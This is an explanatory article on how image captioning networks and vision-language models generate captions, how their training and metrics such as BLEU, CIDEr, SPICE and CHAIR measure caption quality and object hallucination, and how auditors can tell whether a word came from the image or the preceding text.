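# Why image captioning networks are hard to audit, and how their outputs are explained

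## How does a captioning network turn a picture into a sentence?

An image captioning network is a computer program that takes a picture and writes a sentence about it. These captions can tell blind readers what a photograph on a web page shows, and they let people search large image collections by typing words. Early systems detected objects and put their names into sentence templates. From late 2014, research groups at Google, Montreal, Toronto and elsewhere trained neural networks to do the whole job, from pixels to words, using photographs that people had described. Today, general models that answer questions about pictures also write captions on request.

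A network built by Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, captioned a photograph "A white bird perched on top of a red stop sign." Anyone who wants to rely on this caption needs to know whether it is true and what made the network write each word. The second question matters even when the caption is true. Because "sign" is a safe guess after "a red stop", the network could have got the word right without using the picture, and guessing this way would also put "sign" into captions where it does not belong.

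An audit of a captioner checks whether a caption is right and whether the model wrote it for an acceptable reason. Acceptable reasons vary by word. The reason for writing "bird" should be something in the part of the picture where the bird is, while grammar is a good enough reason for writing "of".

### Encoder, decoder and the chain of words

A captioner has two main parts. The encoder turns the image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder writes the caption one token at a time. A token is a whole word in older systems and a word or piece of a word in newer ones. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) took this design from machine translation, where one network condensed a sentence into a vector and a second network wrote the translation from it. They replaced the first network with an image network.

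The decoder gives every possible caption a probability, built up word by word:

p(caption | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | image, word 1) × p(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

The upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sentences and requires no assumptions about pictures. An auditor's trouble starts here, because each word after the first has two kinds of input, the image and the words before it. The formula doesn't specify how much either one counts, so even a network that ignored the image would satisfy it.

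Vinyals and colleagues fed the image in once, as a single vector, before the first word. They also tried feeding it in at every step, but the captions were worse because the network overfitted to noise in the training images. In their design, the decoder's memory must hold any image information used for the tenth word through the previous nine. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) gave the decoder access to the image at every word, through a mechanism they called attention. Most of the early work on explaining captions starts from their design.

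### One word, step by step

The encoder in Xu and colleagues' captioner is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and passes the results through many layers. Other researchers had already trained it to classify photographs. Xu and colleagues take the output of a fairly late layer, a 14 by 14 grid with a vector of 512 numbers at each of its 196 positions. Each vector corresponds only loosely to one place in the picture, because the patches of pixels that feed neighbouring vectors overlap heavily.

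On the text side, the decoder looks up a vector, called an embedding, for the word it has just written. Training moves the embeddings of words with similar uses close together. In Vinyals and colleagues' system, the nearest neighbours of "horse" were "pony", "donkey", "pig", "goat" and "mule".

The embedding goes into a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network that runs the same computation at every word and passes the result to the next step. It keeps a memory cell with three gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new input enters, and how much of the memory shows in the output. That output, called the hidden state or *h*, carries information about the image as well as the text so far. Xu and colleagues start the memory from the average of the 196 image vectors, and Lu and colleagues attach an averaged image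 vector to every word they feed in.

Next comes attention. A small network compares *h* with each region vector *a*ᵢ and produces a score *e*ᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the scores into shares:

αᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / (exp(*e*₁) + exp(*e*₂) + … + exp(*e*₁₉₆))

The attention weights αᵢ are each between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The decoder uses them to average the region vectors into the context vector, *c* = α₁*a*₁ + α₂*a*₂ + …. Since the scores depend on *h*, and *h* depends on the words already written, those words affect which regions get the most weight. Xu and colleagues also built a "hard" version that draws a single region at random, with the αᵢ as the probabilities. The averaging version is differentiable throughout, so ordinary training methods work on it directly.

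A last layer combines *c* and *h* into a score for each word in the vocabulary (10,000 words in Xu and colleagues' model), and a second softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

The network's word probabilities still have to be turned into a caption. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps the *N* best partial captions, extends each of them by every possible next word, and cuts the list back to the best *N*. Vinyals and colleagues used a beam of 20 and lost about two points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human captions, when they switched to greedy search. Later captioners needed much smaller beams; Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found that a beam of two was usually best. Beam search complicates an audit because a word in the finished caption may not have been the most probable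 one at its own step. It may be there because the words that followed gave the caption a higher total probability.

### The same step with invented numbers

Suppose the decoder has written "a white bird perched on top of a red" and the image has only three regions, each represented by a vector of two numbers instead of 512.

| Region | Score | Attention weight | Region vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1.0 | 0.245 | (4, 0) |
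| sign | 2.0 | 0.665 | (0, 4) |
| sky | 0.0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The first number of the context vector is 0.245 × 4 + 0.665 × 0 + 0.090 × 1 = 1.07. The second is 0.245 × 0 + 0.665 × 4 + 0.090 × 1 = 2.75. Lu and colleagues' decoder adds the context vector to the hidden state and multiplies the sum by a learned vector for each word. If the hidden state is (−1, 1), the sum is (0.07, 3.75).

| Candidate | Word vector | Score | Probability |
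|---|---|---|---|
| stop | (0, 1) | 3.75 | 0.80 |
| car | (0.2, 0.6) | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| bird | (1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Greedy search picks "stop". The sign region contributes to this choice, but the network would pick "stop" even without attending to it. If we force all the attention onto the sky, the context vector becomes (1, 1), and "stop" still wins with a probability of 0.63, because the hidden state already favours it. A heat map of this step, which draws the attention weights over the photograph, would show a bright patch on the sign, and a viewer would probably be satisfied with that explanation.

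### A gate between the picture and the decoder's memory

Xu and colleagues' decoder spreads its attention over the image for every word, "of" included. Lu and colleagues gave theirs an alternative. At each step it computes an extra vector, the visual sentinel *s*, by passing the memory cell through one more gate. The sentinel gets a score of its own and competes with the image regions in the same softmax. Its share is β, and the decoder replaces the context vector with a mixture:

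*ĉ* = β*s* + (1 − β)*c*

When β is 1 the mixture contains only the sentinel, and when β is 0 only the attended image features.

Suppose the decoder in the example has now written "stop" and, for simplicity, the region scores and the hidden state are unchanged. The sentinel has a score of 4.6 and the value (−1, 3), so its share is β = 0.90 and the mixture is (−0.79, 2.98). If the candidates are "sign" with the word vector (0, 1), "light" with (0, 0.4) and "bird" with (1, 0), then "sign" gets a probability of 0.91. Moving all the image attention to the sky, with β unchanged, lowers that only to 0.90, so the caption would read the same with almost any heat map at this step.

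Lu and colleagues call 1 − β the visual grounding probability of a word. It was above 0.9 for words such as "red", "woman" and "snowboard" and low for "of". The article "a" had a high value at the start of a sentence, where the decoder needs the picture to determine whether there is one object or several, and a much lower one in "on a table". The value was also low for "phone", because it so often follows "cell". Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish words with no visual content from visual words, such as "phone", that are easy to guess from the text.

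This is close to the number an auditor would want, with two reservations. First, it depends on the training data. When Lu and colleagues trained on two different photograph collections and ranked the shared words by grounding probability, the rankings correlated at only 0.483. Second, a high β does not quite mean that a word came from the text. *Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the sentinel as representing textual information, but the sentinel comes from a memory that, according to Lu and colleagues, also holds visual information. Sun and colleagues also point out that attention maps alone do not separate the image's contribution from the text's, and whether the weights explain anything at all is disputed.

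### Two stages of training

The standard training dataset is Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each. Its original training set has 82,783 images. In the first stage of training, the network goes through a human caption word by word and assigns a probability to each word the person wrote. The loss, known as cross-entropy, is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. In the worked example, the word "stop" would add −ln 0.80 = 0.22 to the loss if the person had written it, while "car" would add 1.71. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

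The loss depends on the probability the network gives the correct word, regardless of how it arrived at that probability. If the network can guess "sign" from "stop" as well as it can read it from the photograph, the loss is the same and training doesn't favor using the photograph. Familiar wording was already common in early work. When Vinyals and colleagues checked their system's best caption for each image, it was in the training set 80% of the time. They attributed this to the small amount of training data, and about half of the top 15 candidates were new. A reused caption can still describe the new picture correctly.

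Xu and colleagues added a second term to the loss for their averaging version. It pushes the total weight each region receives over the whole caption toward 1, so that the network doesn't ignore any part of the image. They report that this improved scores and produced richer captions. The added term also causes some of the movement of attention across the image that is visible in their heat maps.

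During this first stage, the network normally receives the earlier words from the human caption, a practice called teacher forcing, but in use it receives the words it has generated itself. Rennie and colleagues explain that because the network has never learned from its own output, one odd word leads to another. They also object that researchers were training captioners on one objective but ranking them by another, using automatic scores such as CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with the human captions of the same image.

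Their remedy, self-critical sequence training, is a second stage that starts from the cross-entropy model. The network writes one caption by drawing words at random according to its probabilities, and another by greedy search. Both get a CIDEr score. If the random caption scores higher than the greedy one, training raises the probability of its words in proportion to the margin; if it scores lower, training lowers that probability. The human captions are now used only to compute the score, and the network no longer learns to reproduce them word by word.

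The method raised CIDEr scores substantially, from 90.9 to 106.3 for a model without attention and from 99.0 to 111.3 for one with attention (both with greedy search). But it improves whichever score is used as the reward, and other scores can fall. When Rennie and colleagues rewarded METEOR, a different overlap score, the model without attention rose from 24.1 to 25.9 on METEOR but fell from 90.9 to 80.5 on CIDEr. When they forgot to count the end of the sentence as a word, the method rewarded fragments like "with a". A captioner trained this way may also learn to name objects that are absent from the picture, an error known as object hallucination.

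Rennie and colleagues tested their models on a photograph of a red car in water with a city behind it, a scene unlike anything in COCO. After the second stage of training, the group of attention models wrote "a red car is in the water with a city", with an average probability of about 0.81 per word. The group without attention wrote "a man riding a boat in the water", at about 0.88. Its top caption before the second stage had also put a person on a boat, but at about 0.43. The extra training therefore roughly doubled the probability of the error, leaving it above that of the other group's correct caption. This is a single picture, chosen to be hard and printed to show how well the attention models cope, but it gives auditors a reason not to treat a captioner's probabilities as a measure of truth.

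### The present design

Bartosiewicz and Iwanowski (2026), in *Interactions between visual encoder architectures and attention mechanisms in image captioning*, state that recurrent captioners are still widely used where memory or response time is limited, but give no figures to support this. In their tests, a convolutional encoder with soft attention scored 109 on CIDEr with about 35 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

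Researchers now more often study vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a large language model. *LRCP* (2026) describes the layout most of them share, in which a vision encoder is followed by a projector and then a language model. Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models that Google released in 2025, is a good example. Google has since released a successor, described in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), but Gemma 3's design is simple enough to follow in full.

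*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 processes an image. The model takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 square patches, each 14 pixels on a side. A vision encoder of about 417 million parameters turns each patch into a vector. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, and a projector, here a single linear layer, converts the remaining 256 vectors to the width the language model uses for its words. These vectors, now called image tokens, join the tokens of the user's request in one sequence, and the language model writes its response as a continuation of that sequence.

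From the language model's side little has changed. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) puts it as ordinary next-token prediction in which some of the tokens happen to come from an image. The training loss leaves those image tokens out, so the model learns to predict text only. The probability of an answer is again a product with one factor per token, as in Vinyals and colleagues' formula, except that the request now stands beside the image behind every bar:

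p(answer | image, request) = the product, over all tokens, of p(token | image, request, earlier tokens)

The network produces a caption when the request is "describe this picture". Given a different request, the same network reads the text on a receipt or counts the sheep in a photo.

A vision-language model uses a transformer instead of an LSTM. The transformer passes the whole sequence through a stack of blocks rather than keeping a single running state. In each block, every token gathers information from the tokens before it by attention. The block computes a query from the token's vector, and a key and a value from each available token. It compares the query with each key, applies a softmax to get weights, and uses those weights to average the values. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned projections. Sun and colleagues had already studied multi-head attention in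 a recurrent captioner, where it attended only to the image, whereas in a vision-language model it also attends to the words.

### What this changes for an auditor

A 2015 captioner produced one set of attention weights per word, few enough to print on a page. The language model in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 34 blocks, each with several heads. *GroundAnything* (2026), which describes a model of similar size that locates objects in pictures, lists 27 layers with 12 heads in the vision encoder alone, which makes 324 sets of weights for each image position before the language model runs. In the *GroundAnything* model, every language layer also lets a token draw on the whole sequence before it, so one softmax divides the weight between image tokens and words, much as it did between the image regions and the sentinel in Lu and colleagues' model. But each head in each layer makes its own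 split, so there is no single β to read off.

An image token also reflects more than its own square of the grid. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the encoder lets the patches exchange information before passing them on, so each token mixes local detail with the overall scene. A token whose square shows only sky may therefore contain evidence about the bird.

The grid has not become much finer either. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the sizes for two other open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, which are shown here alongside those for Gemma 3 and the first attention captioner.

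| Model | Image side in pixels | Vectors that reach the decoder | Share of the image per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' captioner | 224 | 196 | 1/196 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 336 | 576 | 1/576 |
| InternVL3.5 (14B) | 448 | 256 | 1/256 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 | 256 | 1/256 |

Gemma 3 takes in sixteen times as many pixels as the 2015 system but passes on only a third more vectors. InternVL3.5 can also split a large image into several views and encode each one separately, which captures more detail but leaves several grids to keep track of.

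Captions have also grown longer. Lu and colleagues cut their COCO training captions off at 18 words, whereas a vision-language model will write one or more paragraphs. When it generates its 150th token, its input includes the 149 tokens it has already written. If the second sentence wrongly mentions a dog, the fifth may describe the dog's collar because of that earlier mention.

Newer models also take the user's request as an input, which the old captioners did not. *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that marks regions of the image while it writes text. The internal state behind each mark depends on the image, the instruction and the response so far. If a user asks "What is the bird sitting on?", the question already mentions a bird, so the word "bird" in the answer is not evidence that the model found one in the picture.

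## What do caption scores measure, and what do they miss?

A caption score is a number that a program computes for a caption, usually so that researchers can compare captioners without reading thousands of sentences. An auditor checking whether captions are right will see these scores first, because nearly every captioning paper reports them. Older scores compare a caption with references, which are sentences people wrote about the same picture.

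### Shared words and shared facts

BLEU comes from machine translation. It computes the share of a caption's n-grams, which are runs of *n* words, that also occur in a reference. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it, and a brevity penalty lowers the score of captions shorter than the reference. BLEU-4, the usual version, takes the geometric mean of the shares for runs of one, two, three and four words.

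Suppose the bird in the photograph is a gull, and the only reference caption is "a white bird on a red stop sign". One captioner incorrectly outputs "a white bird on a red car", while another correctly outputs "a gull perched on a stop sign".

| Found in the reference | "a white bird on a red car" | "a gull perched on a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Pairs | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
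| Triples | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Both captions have seven words and the reference has eight, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 8/7) = 0.87. BLEU-2, which counts only single words and word pairs, is 0.87 × √(6/7 × 5/6) = 0.73 for the wrong caption and 0.42 for the right one. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and it gives more weight to how much of the reference the caption covers.

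CIDEr gives rare phrases more weight than common ones. The weight of an n-gram in a sentence is its share of the sentence's n-grams multiplied by log(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of test images and *d* is the number of images whose references contain that n-gram. Each sentence thus becomes a list of weights, *g*ₙ. CIDEr compares the caption *c* with each of its *m* references *s*ⱼ by the cosine between their lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they share nothing:

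CIDErₙ(*c*) = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ cos(*g*ₙ(*c*), *g*ₙ(*s*ⱼ))

CIDEr(*c*) = (CIDEr₁ + CIDEr₂ + CIDEr₃ + CIDEr₄) / 4

The commonly used version, CIDEr-D, also limits the credit for repeated words, penalises differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. Papers usually multiply that number by 100 when reporting it, so a captioner can score 117.

For example, suppose "a" and "on" occur in the references of every image, "white" and "red" in those of one image in ten, "gull" in those of one in a thousand, and the other words in those of one in a hundred. With base-10 logarithms, their weights are 0, 1, 3 and 2 respectively. On single words, the wrong caption now scores 0.51 and the right one 0.47. The gap has almost closed because "stop" and "sign" count for more than "white" and "red". However, "gull" still lowers the right caption's score because the reference doesn't contain it, even though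 the word is accurate and specific. The right caption also scores zero on triples.

SPICE converts sentences into a scene graph of objects, attributes and relations, then computes an F-score from the fraction of the caption's facts that are in the references and the fraction of the references' facts that are in the caption. If we treat "stop sign" as one object, the wrong caption has five facts, and two match the reference (there is a bird, and it is white). "Red" doesn't match because it now describes a car, so the score is 0.40. The right caption scores 0.25 because only the sign matches. A gull is a kind of bird, but "gull" is not a synonym for "bird".

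This example was designed to make the metrics fail. Each COCO photograph has five reference captions, and one of them might well mention a gull. But even with more references, BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE only measure how similar a caption is to what a few people chose to write, without using the picture itself.

CLIPScore compares a caption with the image itself, so it needs no reference captions. It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its own text get similar vectors. The score is 2.5 times the cosine between the image's vector and the caption's, with negative values set to zero. CLIPScore is good at catching captions that belong to a different image, but it is worse at grading captions that roughly fit, according to *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared 33 metrics with human ratings.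 On three recent collections of ratings, CLIPScore agreed with people better than single-word BLEU did over all captions, but less well once the captions with the lowest human score were removed.

### Counting objects that are not there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a score for one specific kind of error. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, comes in two versions:

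CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

To compute either score, a program has to identify the objects named in the caption and the objects in the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues restricted the test to the 80 object classes that COCO's annotators had outlined in the photographs, such as person, bird, bench and dining table. Their program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog.

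An object counts as present if COCO's outlines include it or if any of the human captions mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that with only one of these sources, the program labeled some objects as hallucinations when they were in the image. The annotators outlined only dining tables, while people writing captions also say "table" for coffee tables and side tables. Caption writers also often leave out objects that the annotators outlined.

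In one photograph, a woman is talking on a cell phone. The captioner Neural Baby Talk produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 0.33 and CHAIRₛ is 1. A second captioner, TopDown, produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores 0 on both. Yet the caption with the invented bench scored higher than the correct one on CIDEr (0.87 against 0.54) and SPICE (0.22 against 0.13). The correct caption scored slightly higher only on METEOR (0.26 against 0.23).

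### The captioners of 2018

Rohrbach and colleagues ran CHAIR on the leading captioners of the time, using the standard COCO test images and a beam size of five. Most of them came in two versions, one trained only with cross-entropy and one trained further with the self-critical method, which rewards high CIDEr scores.

| Captioner | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, self-critical | Captions with an absent object, cross-entropy | Captions with an absent object, self-critical |
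|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown with object boxes | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Neural Baby Talk | 105.1 | – | 7.4% | – |

Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an absent object. Among captioners trained with cross-entropy, a higher CIDEr score mostly goes with fewer hallucinations. Self-critical training raised CIDEr for every captioner that had it, but the three that attend to parts of the image hallucinated more afterwards, with TopDown going from 8.4% to 13.6%. The two without attention did not get worse. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr doesn't penalise an invented object enough to discourage it.

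Training with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, had the opposite effect. In a GAN, a second network is trained to distinguish machine captions from human ones, and the captioner is trained to produce captions that the second network classifies as human. Under this training, the share of one captioner's captions that contained hallucinations fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, and human judges in an earlier study had found the captions about as good as before. Yet its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, a drop that would usually be read as a severe loss of quality.

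In the table above, the four captioners that attend to parts of the image hallucinated less than the two that don't (LRCN and FC). In TopDown, most of the benefit came from having a grid of image regions, and a smaller part came from using attention to choose among them. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by removing parts of a reimplemented TopDown. In the full model, 10.8% of captions named an absent object. Replacing attention with a plain average over the regions raised that to 14.2%, and removing the grid altogether raised it to 25.7%.

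They also tested how closely each score correlates with the absence of hallucination in individual captions. The numbers are Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| With absence of hallucination, FC | 0.258 | 0.240 | 0.318 |
| With absence of hallucination, Att2In | 0.228 | 0.210 | 0.284 |
| With absence of hallucination, TopDown | 0.185 | 0.168 | 0.215 |
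| With human ratings | 0.282 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| With human ratings, after adding 1 − CHAIRₛ | 0.321 | 0.299 | 0.277 |

The scores' correlations with hallucination are all low, and they are lowest for TopDown, the best captioner of the three. SPICE tracks hallucination best but human ratings worst. For the ratings, three crowd workers graded five captioners' captions for each of 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding CHAIR to any of the scores brought it slightly closer to these ratings, which shows that people care about invented objects more than the older scores reflect.

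### The limits of CHAIR

CHAIR only catches errors involving objects on its word list. If a caption mentions a lighthouse that isn't there, CHAIR doesn't count the error, because lighthouses are not among its 80 classes. "A black bird under a red stop sign" gets a perfect score for the bird photograph, although the colour and the position are both wrong. So does "a nice outdoor scene", which mentions no listed object. CHAIR also depends on object outlines and human captions, so an auditor can't run it on an unlabelled photograph.

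Caption length also complicates the scores. Suppose every object a captioner mentions has a 6% chance of being absent, independently of the others. A caption that mentions three objects then has a 17% chance of containing a hallucination (1 − 0.94³), and a caption that mentions ten has a 46% chance. Rohrbach and colleagues saw no obvious link between length and hallucination, but their captions averaged about nine words, much shorter than the paragraphs that vision-language models write.

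Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*. They asked a LLaVA model with a 7-billion-parameter language model to "describe this image in detail" for 500 COCO images, and capped the answers at either 512 or 64 tokens.

| Search method | Token limit | Captions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent | Share of the objects present that captions mention |
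|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 512 | 46.2% | 12.9% | 80.3% |
| Greedy | 64 | 21.0% | 6.2% | 66.3% |
| Beam of five | 512 | 49.4% | 13.9% | 79.9% |
| Beam of five | 64 | 18.2% | 5.8% | 64.0% |

Measured by CHAIR, the same model hallucinates objects in 46% or 21% of its captions, depending on the maximum caption length the tester sets. Longer captions give more chances for error, but the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image also doubles, so objects mentioned later must be wrong more often. Beam search scores worse than greedy search with a 512-token limit but better with a 64-token limit. Longer captions also mention more of what is in the image, which CHAIR does not measure.

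The gap between 46% and TopDown's 8.4% therefore doesn't show that captioning has got worse since 2018. Smaller differences also need care. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 48.6% with greedy search for LLaVA-1.5, also with a 7-billion-parameter language model. That is 2.4 points above the figure from Xing and colleagues. Both groups propose a change in training, and their changes lower the rate by 2.4 and 3.2 points, about as much as their figures for the unimproved model differ. With 500 images, the standard error of such a rate is about 2.2 points.

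### Scoring a paragraph

Human votes show that older scores do badly on long captions. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first asked people to grade detailed captions from 1 to 5, but the graders didn't agree with each other, so the researchers instead showed people two captions of the same image and asked which was better. Between October 2024 and February 2025 they collected 6,522 such votes on captions written by 14 models and by people. GPT-4o, then a leading model, matched or beat the human writers.

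Cheng and colleagues then used each automatic score to compare the same pairs of captions. The table shows how often the result (first caption, second caption or tie) matched the human choice, and how well the resulting ranking of captioners correlated with the human ranking.

| Method | Same verdict as people | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
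| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| CAPTURE | 0.525 | 0.613 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.930 |
| A second person | 0.683 | – |

CIDEr and CLIPScore tend to rank these captioners backwards. CAPTURE was designed for detailed captions and matches objects, attributes and relations much as SPICE does, but it agrees with human judgments less often than always picking the longer caption does. Much of METEOR's apparent success may also come from length, because it emphasizes how much of the reference caption is covered.

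The best results come from model judges, vision-language models that receive the image and the captions and choose the better caption. GPT-4o gets close to the level of agreement between two people. It does less well when the captioners are of similar quality, agreeing with the human vote 56% of the time, while two people agree 62% of the time. GPT-4o was also one of the captioners being ranked, so it may favor its own captions. However, Cheng and colleagues compared each score's average win rates with the human ones and found a smaller bias for GPT-4o (4.4%) than for METEOR (8.2%).

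An auditor should also check what voters were asked to reward. Cheng and colleagues told their voters to consider precision and informativeness together and to punish hallucinations severely. In one example, voters preferred a caption that described a painted figure as a possible deity over one that described it as a woman. "Woman" was accurate, but voters chose the other caption because it gave more information. A vote alone therefore doesn't show whether the losing caption was inaccurate or just less informative.

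Zhang and colleagues question all such agreement figures. They showed that Kendall's τ, which measures how often a score puts two captions in the same order as people do, splits exactly into two parts. One part comes from separating the worst captions from the rest, and the other from ordering the rest. On Polaris, a collection with 26,122 test ratings, separating the worst captions accounts for about 70% of the best metric's τ. This task is easy, because comparing a caption's text with the closest reference, without looking at the image, almost perfectly separates captions whose only rating was the lowest from all others. The 2026 *BEiTScore* paper similarly argues that these benchmarks mostly test overall fit on fairly short captions.

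Some metrics had also been trained on the ratings used to test them. Metrics such as Pearl learn from human ratings, and Pearl's training set contains 68.4% of the Polaris test ratings. With that training set, Pearl would have ranked first on Polaris, but it ranked twelfth when Zhang and colleagues retrained it without the duplicates. Model judges with no training on human ratings led the three recent collections, and a judge fine-tuned on such ratings led the three older ones. The evidence therefore still favors model judges under a stricter test, although nobody can rule out that their original training included COCO images and the reference captions for them.

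Caption metrics still make mistakes that matter to an auditor. Zhang and colleagues show a caption that mentions two women when the photograph has a woman and a man. Most metrics scored it high, but the model judge detected the error. In an example from *Rigel* (2026), though, two model judges overrated a caption that described a girl as jumping when she wasn't. G-VEval gave it 0.91 out of 1 and FLEUR gave it 0.82, while people gave it 0.63.

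### Asking questions of the caption

A single grade doesn't show which statement in a paragraph-long caption is wrong. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests captions with 25,650 multiple-choice questions about 346 images, an average of 74 per image. Each question is tied to a region of the image. A language model that can't see the image answers from the caption, or replies that the caption doesn't contain the answer. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and overall accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly.

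| Captioner | Tokens per caption | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 67.7% | 93.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% | 68.7% |

The captioners differ mainly in how much they mention. Across all 13 that Huang and colleagues tested, between 5.5% and 7.3% of the answers given were wrong. Huang and colleagues call this figure a proxy. The language model may have misread a correct caption or guessed right from a vague one, so the figure may differ from the captioners' actual hallucination rate. Caption length also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions led to about 3.7 wrong answers per image and GPT-4o's to about 1.5, even though the two have nearly the same accuracy on the questions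 answered.

Scores depend heavily on the reader. Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions earned an overall accuracy of 68.7% with the standard reader, 43.3% with a smaller model from the same family and 78.2% with Llama 3.1 8B, probably because some readers guess where others decline to answer. The top three captioners ranked in the same order with all three readers. The questions may favour captions in the style of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, since those two models wrote them using region descriptions by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three annotators checked every question against its image, but that check can't remove a bias in what the questions ask about. The individual wrong answers may be the most useful output for an auditor, since each one points to a specific claim and part of the image.

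Every method described so far, including human voting, evaluates only the finished caption. Two captioners could write the same sentences for every test image even if one takes "sign" from the photograph and the other guesses it from the preceding word, "stop". BLEU, CIDEr, CHAIR, a model judge and a panel of voters would give them identical scores. A photograph of a stop light might reveal the difference, if the test set included one, but the score would show only that a word was wrong, not what in the network produced it.

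## Does a word come from the image or from the words before it?

To find out what produced a word, an auditor has to know which of the network's inputs it depended on, but the earlier words also came from the image. If a captioner has written "a plate of food with broccoli and a", then "broccoli" is probably there because of something in the photograph, and it now makes "fork" a likely next word. Those eight words carry evidence about this particular picture, and they also make the network more likely to use phrasing common to any text about food. A caption therefore can't be cleanly sorted into words from the image and words from the text.

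### Changing the image, with and without the caption

An auditor can replace the image and measure how much a word's probability changes. The image's direct effect on the word is the change when the earlier words stay the same. Its total effect is the change when the network also rewrites the earlier words to suit the new image.

Suppose the photograph shows a plate of broccoli with no fork, and the replacement shows a dog on a beach. The probabilities in this example are invented.

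| Image | Words before | Probability of "fork" |
|---|---|---|
| plate | a plate of food with broccoli and a | 0.40 |
| beach | a plate of food with broccoli and a | 0.36 |
| beach | a dog running on a beach with a | 0.001 |

The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, and the total effect is 0.40 − 0.001 = 0.399. The difference, 0.359, is the image's influence on "fork" through the earlier words. Someone who measured only one of these effects would conclude that the image had almost nothing to do with the word or that it was almost entirely responsible for it, depending on which effect they measured.

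We can't tell from either number whether there is a fork in the photograph. The results might be much the same with a real fork beside the plate, because the words alone already make "fork" likely. The choice of replacement image also matters. Switching to a beach changes everything, whereas editing a fork into the original photograph would test the effect of the fork alone. A beach photograph paired with a sentence about broccoli is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's probabilities may be erratic.

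### Fixed captions in recurrent networks

Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018), in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, ran this test on four recurrent captioners without attention. They fed each network its own caption again, word by word, but replaced the original image with the test image whose features were least like it, and measured how much the word probabilities changed. They also computed gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in the image features would affect the probability of the next word.

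In nine-word captions, both measures peaked at the second and ninth words, which were nouns 77% and 89% of the time. But by the gradient measure, the image mattered less at the ninth word than at the second, even though the ninth was more often a noun. Tanti and colleagues think the main reason is that a longer run of earlier words predicts the next word better. Loss of the image from the recurrent memory can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient also fell in the one network of the four that never puts the image into that memory and joins it to the text only at the last layer. Such loss probably contributes in the network that receives the image only once, as its starting memory, because the decline was steeper there.

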